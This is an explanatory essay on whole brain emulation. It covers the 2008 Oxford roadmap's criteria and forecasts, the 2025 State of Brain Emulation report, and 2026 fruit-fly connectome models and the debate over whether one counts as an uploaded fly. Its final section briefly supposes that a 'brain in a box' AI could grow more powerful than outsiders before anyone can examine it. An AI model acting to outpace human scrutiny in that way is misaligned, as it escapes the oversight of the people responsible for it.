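Claims about whole brain emulation should be easier to test than claims about AGI, because an emulation would have an original to compare it with and an AGI does not. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew a similar contrast in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, writing that emulation "appears to have a well-defined goal", whereas AI had no clear measure of how far away success was. Their report grew out of a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in May 2007.

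Earlier writers mostly called the idea "uploading". In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined replacing a brain piece by piece with artificial parts that did the same work. In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson wrote about "uploads", software copies of particular people, and about an economy that could copy its workers. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the Oxford workshop, proposed the name "whole brain emulation" in 2000, according to an interview by Luke Muehlhauser.

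Sandberg and Bostrom added a detailed account of what a copy would have to contain and how to tell whether it works. They also adopted Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing an unbuilt technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty.

### Emulation and simulation

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by reproducing the other machine's basic operations. In the roadmap's terms, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results. Suppose one calculator works out 12 times 13 by long multiplication and another looks up the answer in a table. Both show 156, but the second only simulates the first.

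A footnote in the roadmap gives a stricter version. A system has a state x, which changes according to a rule f, and it produces an output through a rule g:

> x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Here t is time, I is the input and O is the output. A model with its own state X and rule F simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is matched to exactly one state of the original.

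No model of a brain is likely to meet this standard for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny error in the starting state grows until the model no longer matches the brain. Because living brains work despite considerable random noise, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard that only requires the model's errors to be smaller than that noise. The emulation may then do something the original did not, as long as the original might have done it.

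Behaving like a person is not enough to show that a model is an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it couldn't. A scientist quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* calls large language models "brain simulators" in a sense, because they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture.

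The roadmap also claims that people can copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, provided they have a database of its components and the rules by which each component changes from moment to moment. For example, if rhythmic firing across the brain helps to bind ideas together, a correct model of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if nobody knows what it is for. Similarly, a programmer can write an emulator for an old games console without knowing how to win its games.

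Sandberg and Bostrom qualify this claim. Researchers need some understanding to recognise which data matter, and they need to know enough about a brain's behaviour to test the copy. They do not need a theory of how neurons produce intelligence or consciousness.

### How much detail to copy

An emulation has to include every relevant property of the brain, but nobody knows which properties are relevant. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain.

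| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them |
| 3. Populations of neurons | The average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of individual neurons and the changing state of their synapses (connections) |
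| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in small compartments of each neuron |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and the chemicals of metabolism |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also how proteins have joined together |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where they are inside the cell |
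| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the table need far more computing power but less understanding, because physicists know a great deal about how molecules move, while the computations of a whole brain region are probably very complicated. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations might need elements of level 8 or 9.

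Emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a cut-off below which a system's details can be ignored when predicting its larger-scale behaviour. A programmer can predict what a computer will do from its ones and zeros, without tracking the electrons in its circuits. Turbulent water has no such cut-off, because small eddies keep influencing large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one cut-off above the level of atoms, and accept that emulation would be infeasible if someone showed that the brain had none.

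That is an unusually clear statement of what would prove a plan wrong, but the proof would be hard to get, because if a model at level 5 failed, its builders could reply that they needed level 6, then level 7. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest modeling the same small piece of nervous system at several levels to find the coarsest one that still reproduces what it does. This could show that a level is sufficient for that piece, though a larger brain might need more detail.

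### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom list what a model should achieve separately from the level of detail that goes into it. A very detailed model could fail all the higher criteria because of a bad scan, and a fairly coarse one might meet them. The right-hand column below gives an observation that would show success. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest some of these and leave others open.

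| Criterion | What it requires | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Parts list | An inventory of every object at some size scale, with its properties and interactions | New tissue samples contain nothing that is missing from the list |
| 1b. Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a brain | The scan covers the whole brain, and the same method makes few errors on tissue of known structure |
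| 2. Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object has an entry | Measurements of sampled cells agree with their entries |
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or waking | The model's activity falls within the range of recordings from real brains |
| 4. Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and ability to learn | The model does as well as living members of the species on tests of both |
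| 5. Individual emulation | Activity more like the original's than any other brain's, with most of its memories and skills | The model knows things that only the original had learned |
| 6a. Social role | The ability to fill a particular role, such as a human job | An employer accepts its work or, in the extreme case, friends can't tell it from the original |
| 6b. Mind | Conscious experience of the same kind as the original's | No outside observation |
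| 6c. Personal identity | Being the same person, or a surviving continuation of that person | No outside observation |

Criteria 1a to 2 are milestones that fall short of emulation. The parts list is easier to refute than to confirm, because a single new discovery would show it was incomplete. In 2008 neuroscientists knew of about ten major neurotransmitters and more than 200 other signalling chemicals, and were still finding new ones.

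Part of criterion 5 requires only that the emulation resemble the original brain more than any other. A poor copy could meet that requirement, just as a blurred photograph of a face may resemble its subject more than anyone else. Keeping "most" memories and skills is a stronger requirement, but testing it needs a list of memories and a pass mark. The roadmap suggests training an animal before the scan and checking whether the emulation has kept the training. Suppose researchers train 20 mice to expect food after one of two smells, chosen for each mouse by a coin toss, and then scan and emulate them all. If every emulation prefers the right smell, luck is a very poor explanation, because guessing would produce that result only about once in a million attempts.

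A system could meet criterion 6a without being an emulation. Wellyanto and colleagues imitated a researcher without using a brain scan, and the imitation sometimes fooled the researcher's friends and coworkers. A better chatbot might fool them completely. Muehlhauser nevertheless defined success as meeting 6a in his interview with Koene, to set aside questions of consciousness and identity. That definition suits a forecast about jobs, but a forecast about emulation in particular would also need criterion 5.

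Criterion 6b has the problem that John Searle raised about conversation. An accurate emulation of a conscious person would say it was conscious whether or not it was, because the original would say so. Comparing its internal activity with the original's wouldn't help either, because both sides of the argument expect a match. For 6c, if two emulations were made from one scan, both would remember the original's childhood and sincerely claim to be that person. Everyone could agree on every fact about how the copies were made and still disagree about whether either claim is right.

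Sandberg and Bostrom recognise this. They mark 6b and 6c as involving philosophical criteria, describe all three parts of criterion 6 as hard to turn into tests, and concentrate on criteria 1 to 5.

### How the level of detail changes the date

For each level, the roadmap estimates the computing power needed to run a human brain in real time. At level 6, for example, it divides the neurons into 10¹⁶ compartments and tracks 100 chemicals in each, which makes 10¹⁸ quantities. Each quantity needs 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, so the total is 10²⁵ operations per second.

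Sandberg and Bostrom then use two price trends to calculate when $1 million will buy that much computing power. In the faster trend, based on supercomputers, a dollar buys ten times as much every 3.7 years. In the slower one, based on ordinary computers, this takes 6.4 years.

| Level | Operations per second | Memory | Year (fast trend) | Year (slow trend) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 terabytes | 2019 | 2042 |
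| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 10,000 terabytes | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 terabytes | 2044 | 2087 |

The dates for these three levels, which most workshop participants favoured, run from 2019 to 2087. Moving from level 4 to level 6 adds 25 years on the fast trend and 45 on the slow one. If emulation requires simulating single molecules, the fast trend gives 2111 and the slow one 2201. A project with $1 billion could buy the same computing power about 11 years earlier on the fast trend and 19 years earlier on the slow one. The claim that the hardware for brain emulation will be affordable by 2040 could therefore be true or false depending on the level and the budget, even if everyone agreed on the price of computers.

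Some of the dates have passed. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the American supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a supercomputer typically costs about $600 million. At that rate, the computing power needed at level 4 would cost roughly $350 million. For 2024, when El Capitan reached this speed, the fast trend implied a price of about $45,000 and the slow trend about $650 million, before inflation. The slow trend was fairly close, but the 2019 date was badly wrong.

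The roadmap's forecasts look more accurate if AI chips are counted, because these chips do less precise arithmetic much more cheaply. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that xAI's Colossus cluster, with its original 100,000 chips, could in theory exceed 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. About a thousand of those chips would reach the figure for level 4, but they sold for far more than the $1,000 each that the roadmap's budget would allow. Level 5 would take a cluster about a hundred times as fast as the original Colossus, and on the fast trend, $1 billion should have bought that much computing power in 2022.

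The roadmap predicted that memory would be the easier requirement to meet, and that $1 million would buy enough for levels 4 and 5 by 2019. The supercomputer El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, less than level 4 requires. It has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading 2004 supercomputer but only 540 times the memory. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and the connections between chips to be the main hardware bottlenecks for large brains.

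Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple spiking neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. The model had 47.8 trillion synapses, about a twentieth of the number the roadmap assumes. Its wiring came from brain imaging that shows how strongly regions connect but not which neurons do. After fitting, the model's activity correlated at 0.75 with real brain scans across the cortex. Hardware can therefore run a model with this many neurons, but this model could not meet criterion 5 at any speed because it lacks a particular person's wiring.

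### Koene's objection

In 2014 Koene told Muehlhauser that the people behind the 2008 report largely agreed that it was not really a roadmap, because it contained no concrete plan for getting to an emulation. His main complaint was that it dealt almost entirely with the brain's structure and neglected system identification. In system identification, an engineer who can't see inside a device measures its input and output signals and works out a function that turns one into the other. Koene thought emulation would require doing this for small pieces throughout the brain, with a great deal of recording from living tissue. As a proof of principle he cited Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus, which predicts the output of a piece of brain from its input.

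A scan of a dead brain may not contain the information needed to set a model's parameters. For example, according to the roadmap, many synapses are "silent". They lack the receptors to pass on a signal normally, but look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope. Two neurons can also produce the same activity with different combinations of ion channels.

Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged this problem, calling the estimation of parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue". One of their milestones was to show that a scan can reveal every relevant function, and they suggested staining tissue to make particular receptors visible. But Koene is right that they offered no general method, and their cost estimates and dates don't include finding one.

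Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports his view. Biologists published a map of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986, and according to the 2008 roadmap there was no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate. In 2011 the researcher David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating the worm were still an open problem in 2020. It was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025). An experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues helps to explain why. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often did not travel as the wiring map predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

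Koene considered the worm a poor guide to humans. Most of its neurons don't fire in spikes, and each neuron does such a specialised job that he compared them to 302 separate brain regions. He preferred the fruit fly, and guessed that a first emulation of one was at least 15 to 17 years away, or 2029 to 2031 at the earliest.

Other evidence is more encouraging for working from scans. Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in part of the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues propose extending this approach by collecting wiring maps and recordings from small animals, learning how structure determines function, and applying the result to larger brains. They regard the problem of inferring function from structure as unsolved. The essay *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* similarly separates scanning a particular brain from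 a task it calls "functionalization".

### The 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues keep the roadmap's distinction between emulation and simulation but change what an emulation requires. The 2008 report required scanning a brain, interpreting the scan, and running the resulting model. The 2025 report requires recording a living brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model connected to a real or virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues concede much of Koene's point by making recording a basic requirement.

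They also define a "minimal brain emulation". In the summary on the website of a later edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, such a model must:

- include approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate map of the connections between them;
- represent different types of cell;
- treat each neuron as at least a single point that can receive and send signals;
- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

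The first edition counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. The later edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

An auditor could check most of this list by reading the model's code and data, which makes it easier to apply than the roadmap's higher criteria. But the list only specifies what the model must contain. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, or how well the model's predictions match a real brain, as a separate question, and stress that a minimal emulation need not be faithful. The list doesn't mention learning either. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a human emulation whose synapses never changed would be like a severely confused person who cannot form new memories. Such an emulation could meet the 2025 minimum and still fail criterion 4.

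Zanichelli and colleagues want a set of tests for faithfulness, because each one alone has gaps. In ZAPBench, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and predicts the next 30 seconds, and its score is the average error across more than 70,000 neurons. A program could do well at this by learning statistical patterns, without a wiring map. An "embodied Turing test" would compare a virtual animal's behaviour with a real one's in unfamiliar surroundings, but it wouldn't examine what happens inside the model, so in the roadmap's terms it tests for simulation. Stimulating or silencing the same neurons in both the model and the animal is a better test of whether they work the same way.

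The table shows how far recording and mapping had progressed in 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | About 50% | About ten individuals |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Several brains imaged, with corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Tens of thousands | A female brain and a male central nervous system |
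| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

Even the best recordings are less complete than these figures suggest. Most methods that cover many neurons take 1 to 30 images a second, too few to catch individual spikes. The recordings last minutes or hours, usually with the animal's head held still. In the human sample, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 cells.

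The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* (2025) projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to roughly $100 billion. With 2025 technology, imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes working in parallel.

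The later edition estimates that running a human brain would take about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes of memory. This is within roughly a factor of ten of the roadmap's estimate for level 4, but such figures are still uncertain. Between the two editions, the estimate for a mouse rose from about 0.1 quadrillion operations per second to between 5 and 10 quadrillion. On the roadmap's slow trend, an increase of that size delays affordable hardware by 11 to 13 years.

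Sandberg and Bostrom expected that computing power and money for large-scale scanning would be the most likely limits on emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* instead names the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the brains researchers can map and how much activity they can record in them. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that complete recordings of individual neurons will never be possible in humans.

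If they are right, having the original brain to compare with helps less with a human emulation than with a fly emulation. Researchers could test the emulation for the person's memories, skills and behaviour, and compare brain activity in a few small areas, but they could never check the whole model against the living brain neuron by neuron, so they would have to rely on methods that had worked in smaller animals.

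*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A bet on this would need to specify whether a minimal emulation is enough, because a model of a fly could have all the ingredients on the list years before anyone shows that it behaves like a fly for the same reasons a fly does.

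## Fruit-fly brain models: has an emulation been built?

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems claimed to have gone well beyond a minimal emulation of a fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the simulated insect "a real uploaded animal". A video showed it walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Its brain was a model that researchers had published in 2024, without a simulated body.

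### From a wiring map to a running model

The model uses FlyWire, a connectome of a female fly's brain with about 139,000 neurons and over 50 million synapses. FlyWire leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the paper that describes FlyWire, acknowledges that one could reasonably require a connectome to include the cord.

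A map doesn't do anything until someone adds rules for how neurons behave. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, chose one of the simplest rules, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It resembles a leaking bucket that tips over when full. Input raises the neuron's voltage, which steadily drains back to a resting value. If the voltage reaches a threshold first, the neuron fires a spike and resets. The equations are:

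> dv/dt = (g − (v + 52)) / 20 and dg/dt = −g / 5

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, g is the input from other neurons, and t is the time in milliseconds. The resting voltage is −52 millivolts and the threshold for firing is −45. When a neuron fires, it changes g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The change is positive if the connection is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. By these equations, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so neurons usually need several inputs close together in time.

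Only part of this comes from the fly in the scan:

- **The connections and their relative strengths** come from the map, with synapse counts standing in for strength.
- **The signs** come from software that predicts each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images.
- **The 0.275 millivolts** is the model's one free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that sugar input would drive a feeding neuron.
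- **All the other values** come from earlier models and recordings and are the same for every neuron.

The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, electrical connections between them, hormones, learning and spontaneous activity. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, describes this kind of simulation as "a twin of the wiring" rather than of the living brain.

### What the 2024 model predicted

Shiu and colleagues made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and checked whether MN9 responded. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. It responded in every simulation, but in only 1 of 100 when they shuffled the connection strengths at random.

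The researchers then tested the model's predictions in living flies. They used genetic tools and light to activate each of 106 types of neuron and checked whether the fly extended its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause an extension, and 10 did. Of the 95 types that it predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types don't cause an extension, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87%. It is more informative that the model identified 10 of the 14 types that did cause one.

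Some other predictions were more surprising. Researchers had linked one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, to an attraction to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to overcome strong sugar, and both predictions proved correct. The model also predicted that two groups of touch neurons would affect a grooming neuron differently, although both connect to it directly, and recordings confirmed this.

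Shiu and colleagues could check 164 predictions, and 91% agreed with the experiments. Without the screen of 106 types, the figure was 84%. The model did worst with inhibitory neurons, because its neurons are silent until something drives them, and inhibition cannot quieten a silent neuron. It also failed on a neuron that probably acts through slower chemical signals. Even so, this was a serious test of whether the model works as the fly does, because they intervened on the same neurons in both and compared the results.

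### Eon's virtual fly

Two days after the announcement, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the demonstration worked. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes information from the virtual body to the brain model and back. The table lists the parts of the demonstration separately.

| What happens in the video | What produces it |
|---|---|
| The fly notices sugar or dust | The software makes selected sensory neurons fire in the brain model |
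| It turns, walks, grooms or eats | A few selected neurons in the brain model trigger each action, through rules that Eon set by hand |
| Its legs move in a coordinated way | Separate controllers, which had learned to imitate real flies |
| The visual system lights up | A separate model of fly vision, whose activity Eon calls "decorative" because it barely affects behaviour |

Eon simulated none of the about 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn a command such as "go forward" into leg movements in a living fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) replaced the connectome. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body already able to balance and walk can turn even badly timed signals into proper steps, which hides the brain model's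 mistakes.

Andregg announced that the uploaded fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but Eon's technical post includes no such measurement of the virtual fly. In earlier work by Shiu and colleagues, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments, and Shiu now works at Eon, so the figure almost certainly comes from that work. If so, it describes the brain model without a body, mostly its predictions of which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, and not how often the virtual fly did what a real one would do. The co-founder was clearer on this point in an announcement reproduced in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, attributing a figure of 95% to the earlier, disembodied model.

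Eon was open about most of the limitations. Andregg wrote that the fly could not form long-term memories, and that nobody had scanned the body, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons. In its technical post, Eon lists hunger, arousal and learning among the missing features and warns against reading the results as proof that structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu says that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

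It is unclear whether the brain model meets even the minimal definition that Zanichelli and colleagues proposed in 2025. The model has nearly all the neurons of a fly's brain, an accurate map and spikes at a realistic timescale. But the definition also requires different types of cell, and the model's neurons are identical apart from their connections and signs. Andregg has argued, reasonably, that uploading comes in levels, but Preserving Hope replies that by this standard the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon did anything with it.

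### The male connectome and the flies that played Doom

On 3 September 2026, researchers from Google, the Janelia research campus and Cambridge published a connectome of a male fly in *Cell*. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that it has about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types. The connectome includes the nerve cord, so a modeller can follow a path from the senses to the motor neurons within one animal. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes an earlier map of a female fly that also joins the brain and nerve cord. The male map is still incomplete in places. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that only 40.1% of its synaptic connections have checked neurons at both ends.

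Anyone could download the map, and within days people had connected it to video games. Evan Smith, a Georgia Tech student, used GPT-6 Astra to put a fly into Minecraft two days after the paper came out, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026). Others used the map to run Doom and Super Mario 64, hit blocks in the rhythm game Beat Saber, and trade Bitcoin.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concludes that most of the demonstrations with available source code don't show a full loop from sensation to movement. In a full loop, what the fly sees changes what its neurons do, the neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the fly sees next. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and made little use of its vision. Other developers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome itself, and in those cases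 Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point". A trained program can learn to play a game from almost any sufficiently rich source of signals.

At least one hobbyist project has a closed loop. In *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a webcam drives the male fly's visual neurons, its motor neurons drive a small walking machine, and the machine's motion sensors send signals back. The builder notes that the Doom and Super Mario 64 systems lack this return path. But a closed loop only means that the system's actions affect its later inputs, which is also true of a thermostat.

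### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington group showed that a realistic walk can prove little about the brain model behind it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly the brain of the roundworm *C. elegans*, and the fly still walked realistically. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total.

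They built the sphinx in three steps:

1. They simulated the worm's neurons, using synapse counts for the strengths and transmitters for the signs. They did not train this part.
2. They sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through a random mixture, without regard to what each neuron normally senses.
3. They trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's 42 leg actuators. The training rewarded it for copying the recorded leg movements of real flies.

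The model walked very realistically, with natural joint angles and coordination between the legs. Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless" because all the learning took place in the added network. Someone who judged only the walking might rate this worm model as highly as a faithful copy of a fly.

The experiment differs from Eon's system because Eon's controllers could already walk and the brain model only triggered them, whereas the sphinx's network learned to walk from the worm's activity. Still, both include a part trained on the behaviour that was supposed to show the brain model worked, which weakens both as evidence. The sphinx therefore shows that walking isn't evidence for Eon's claim, but it doesn't show that Eon's brain model is no better than a worm's.

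Brunton and colleagues also suggest that a random network could have replaced the worm's brain. They did not test this, and reviewers for the journal eLife, which published the study in August, asked for versions with a random network and a shuffled connectome. One reviewer of *The digital sphinx* points out that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the trained network may have used a real rhythm. Rhythm is common in nervous systems, and the same approach might fail for tasks such as navigating by sight. The reviewer also asks how the researchers would have recognised a useless model if they had put a fly's brain in it and connected the senses correctly. The researchers' answer is to ground every connection between brain and body in biology and to check predictions in experiments.

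### Beating a scrambled connectome

One way to test whether a model's behavior depends on the fly's particular wiring is to scramble the wiring and compare the model's behavior before and after. The usual method takes two connections, from neuron A to B and from C to D, and replaces them with connections from A to D and from C to B. After many swaps, every neuron has as many inputs and outputs as before but different partners. If the scrambled model behaves just as well, the fly's particular wiring was not responsible for the behavior.

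Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, did this for the leg circuits in two male connectomes. They compared each with 30 rewired networks, adjusted the same three settings for every network, and trained no connections. Many rewired networks produced a rhythm, and 9 of the 30 for one connectome and 14 of the 30 for the other were at least as rhythmic as the real network. A walking rhythm is therefore a poor test of a connectome. The real wiring was better at making opposing muscles alternate. On a scale where 1 means perfect alternation, the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, and the best rewired ones scored 0.14 and 0.08. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit its opponent, and no rewired network had this pattern.

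Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, scrambled a whole nervous system. They ran the female brain-and-cord map in the virtual body that Eon had used, leaving the 2024 model's parameters unchanged. Twenty simulated flies, which differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions, each searched for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas.

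| Version of the fly | Sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Rewired | 5.80 (18%) |
| Without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

When Minnick and colleagues replayed a fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated start, so that it couldn't respond to its senses, it reached 2% of the sources. It reached 94% from the same start when it could respond to them. According to Mineault, most of the games lacked this full loop between sensing and movement.

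The connectome contributes less to the navigation than the table suggests. A hand-written rule calculates each turn by comparing the odour on the left and right. The brain model supplies a number that sets how strongly the fly turns towards or away from the odour. When Minnick and colleagues fixed this number at roughly its normal value, flies without a mushroom body reached all three sources in a smaller arena, and rewired flies reached an average of 2.55. The experiment shows that the real wiring turns an odour into a strong signal to approach and that scrambled wiring mostly doesn't, but it doesn't show that the wiring can steer the fly.

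Scrambling can also destroy a network's general features. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), rewiring the male connectome removed many of its two-way connections and shortened the paths from the senses to the outputs. A real network might beat such a control because of those features rather than its exact wiring. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) uses a stricter control that moves inputs only between neighbouring neurons. Some of Guan and colleagues' controls kept the number of connections between different legs and between neurons of different developmental origins, and the real wiring still coordinated the muscles better.

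The answer also depends on what one measures. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) finds that, in a fly larva's brain, the number and strength of each neuron's connections largely determine the overall response, while the exact wiring determines where inputs go.

### Damage, stimulation and recorded activity

A scrambled control shows that the model depends on its wiring, but showing that the model works like a fly requires a comparison with living flies. Shiu and colleagues made this comparison by switching neurons on and off. Minnick and colleagues used criteria they had written down beforehand to compare their model with published experiments on 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known. Seven pathways met the criteria, four failed, and the other four worked only under added conditions or in ways the model could not fully test.

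Two of the seven passes are less convincing than they look. In living flies, activating a neuron called DNa02 on one side turns the fly towards that side. To pass, the model only had to produce more drive to the legs on that side, which it did, but in the simulated body this turns the fly away. The real neuron shortens the steps on its own side, but the model's network was silent, so there were no steps to shorten. With some background activity, the model's response began to change in the right direction, though it narrowly missed the threshold that Minnick and colleagues had set. The pathway that triggers an escape jump failed at first for a different reason. In the animal, it relies partly on an electrical connection, which the map doesn't record, and it worked once the researchers added one by hand.

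The clearest mismatch with recorded activity involved smell. In real flies, 5 to 10% of the mushroom body's main cells respond to a given odour. In the model, 68% did, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. Different odours activated largely the same cells, so the model could barely tell them apart, yet the simulated fly still found odours 95% of the time. To bring the share of responding cells near the real range, Minnick and colleagues had to reduce the output of one class of neuron to 15% of the value that the map implied.

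Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants to judge emulations mainly by this kind of correspondence: whether neurons fire in the same patterns and sequences as in a living fly, including when the fly isn't doing a task. One proposed test is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons whose activity shifts as the animal turns. Models of that circuit alone have reproduced this shift, but nobody appears to have compared a whole-fly model with recordings neuron by neuron across many behaviours.

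### Forming memories and keeping old ones

Eon's fly could not learn, because its connections never changed. Minnick and colleagues added a learning rule to their simulated fly. When a simulated punishment signal arrived while the fly was smelling an odour, the rule weakened connections from active cells in the mushroom body. Before training, all 20 flies went to the odour, and afterwards none did.

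Flies that received the punishment signal without the odour avoided the odour just as much, so the avoidance did not show that flies had learned to link the two. The learning rule weakened the same connections in both cases because the overactive cells were firing even without the odour. In the version with the corrected smell system, only flies that had received both together avoided the odour, and all 20 of the others still went to it. Comparisons with untrained smells and unpaired punishment revealed the problem; watching trained flies turn away would not have revealed it. The researchers still supplied the learning rule and the punishment signal themselves.

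No fly model has met the 2008 roadmap's standard for an emulation of the species, which requires its full range of behaviour and learning. Nobody appears to have tried the test for an emulation of an individual, which is to train a fly, scan it and check whether the model reproduces what the fly learned. The maps may not yet be accurate enough for that test. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that, in the compass circuit, two reconstructions can differ about as much as two flies do. A researcher therefore could not be sure whether an unusual feature of one fly's wiring reflected a memory or an error in the map.

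## Brain in a box: from a 2011 debate to numerical predictions

Researchers can compare a model of a fly with a real fly at every stage, but if anyone ever builds a brain in a box, outsiders might have nothing to examine until it is already more powerful than they are.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the organisation that later became MIRI, used the phrase on 29 June 2011 in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky said "I love that phrase, so I stole it" and credited it to an unnamed "someone else". The transcript appears in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011).

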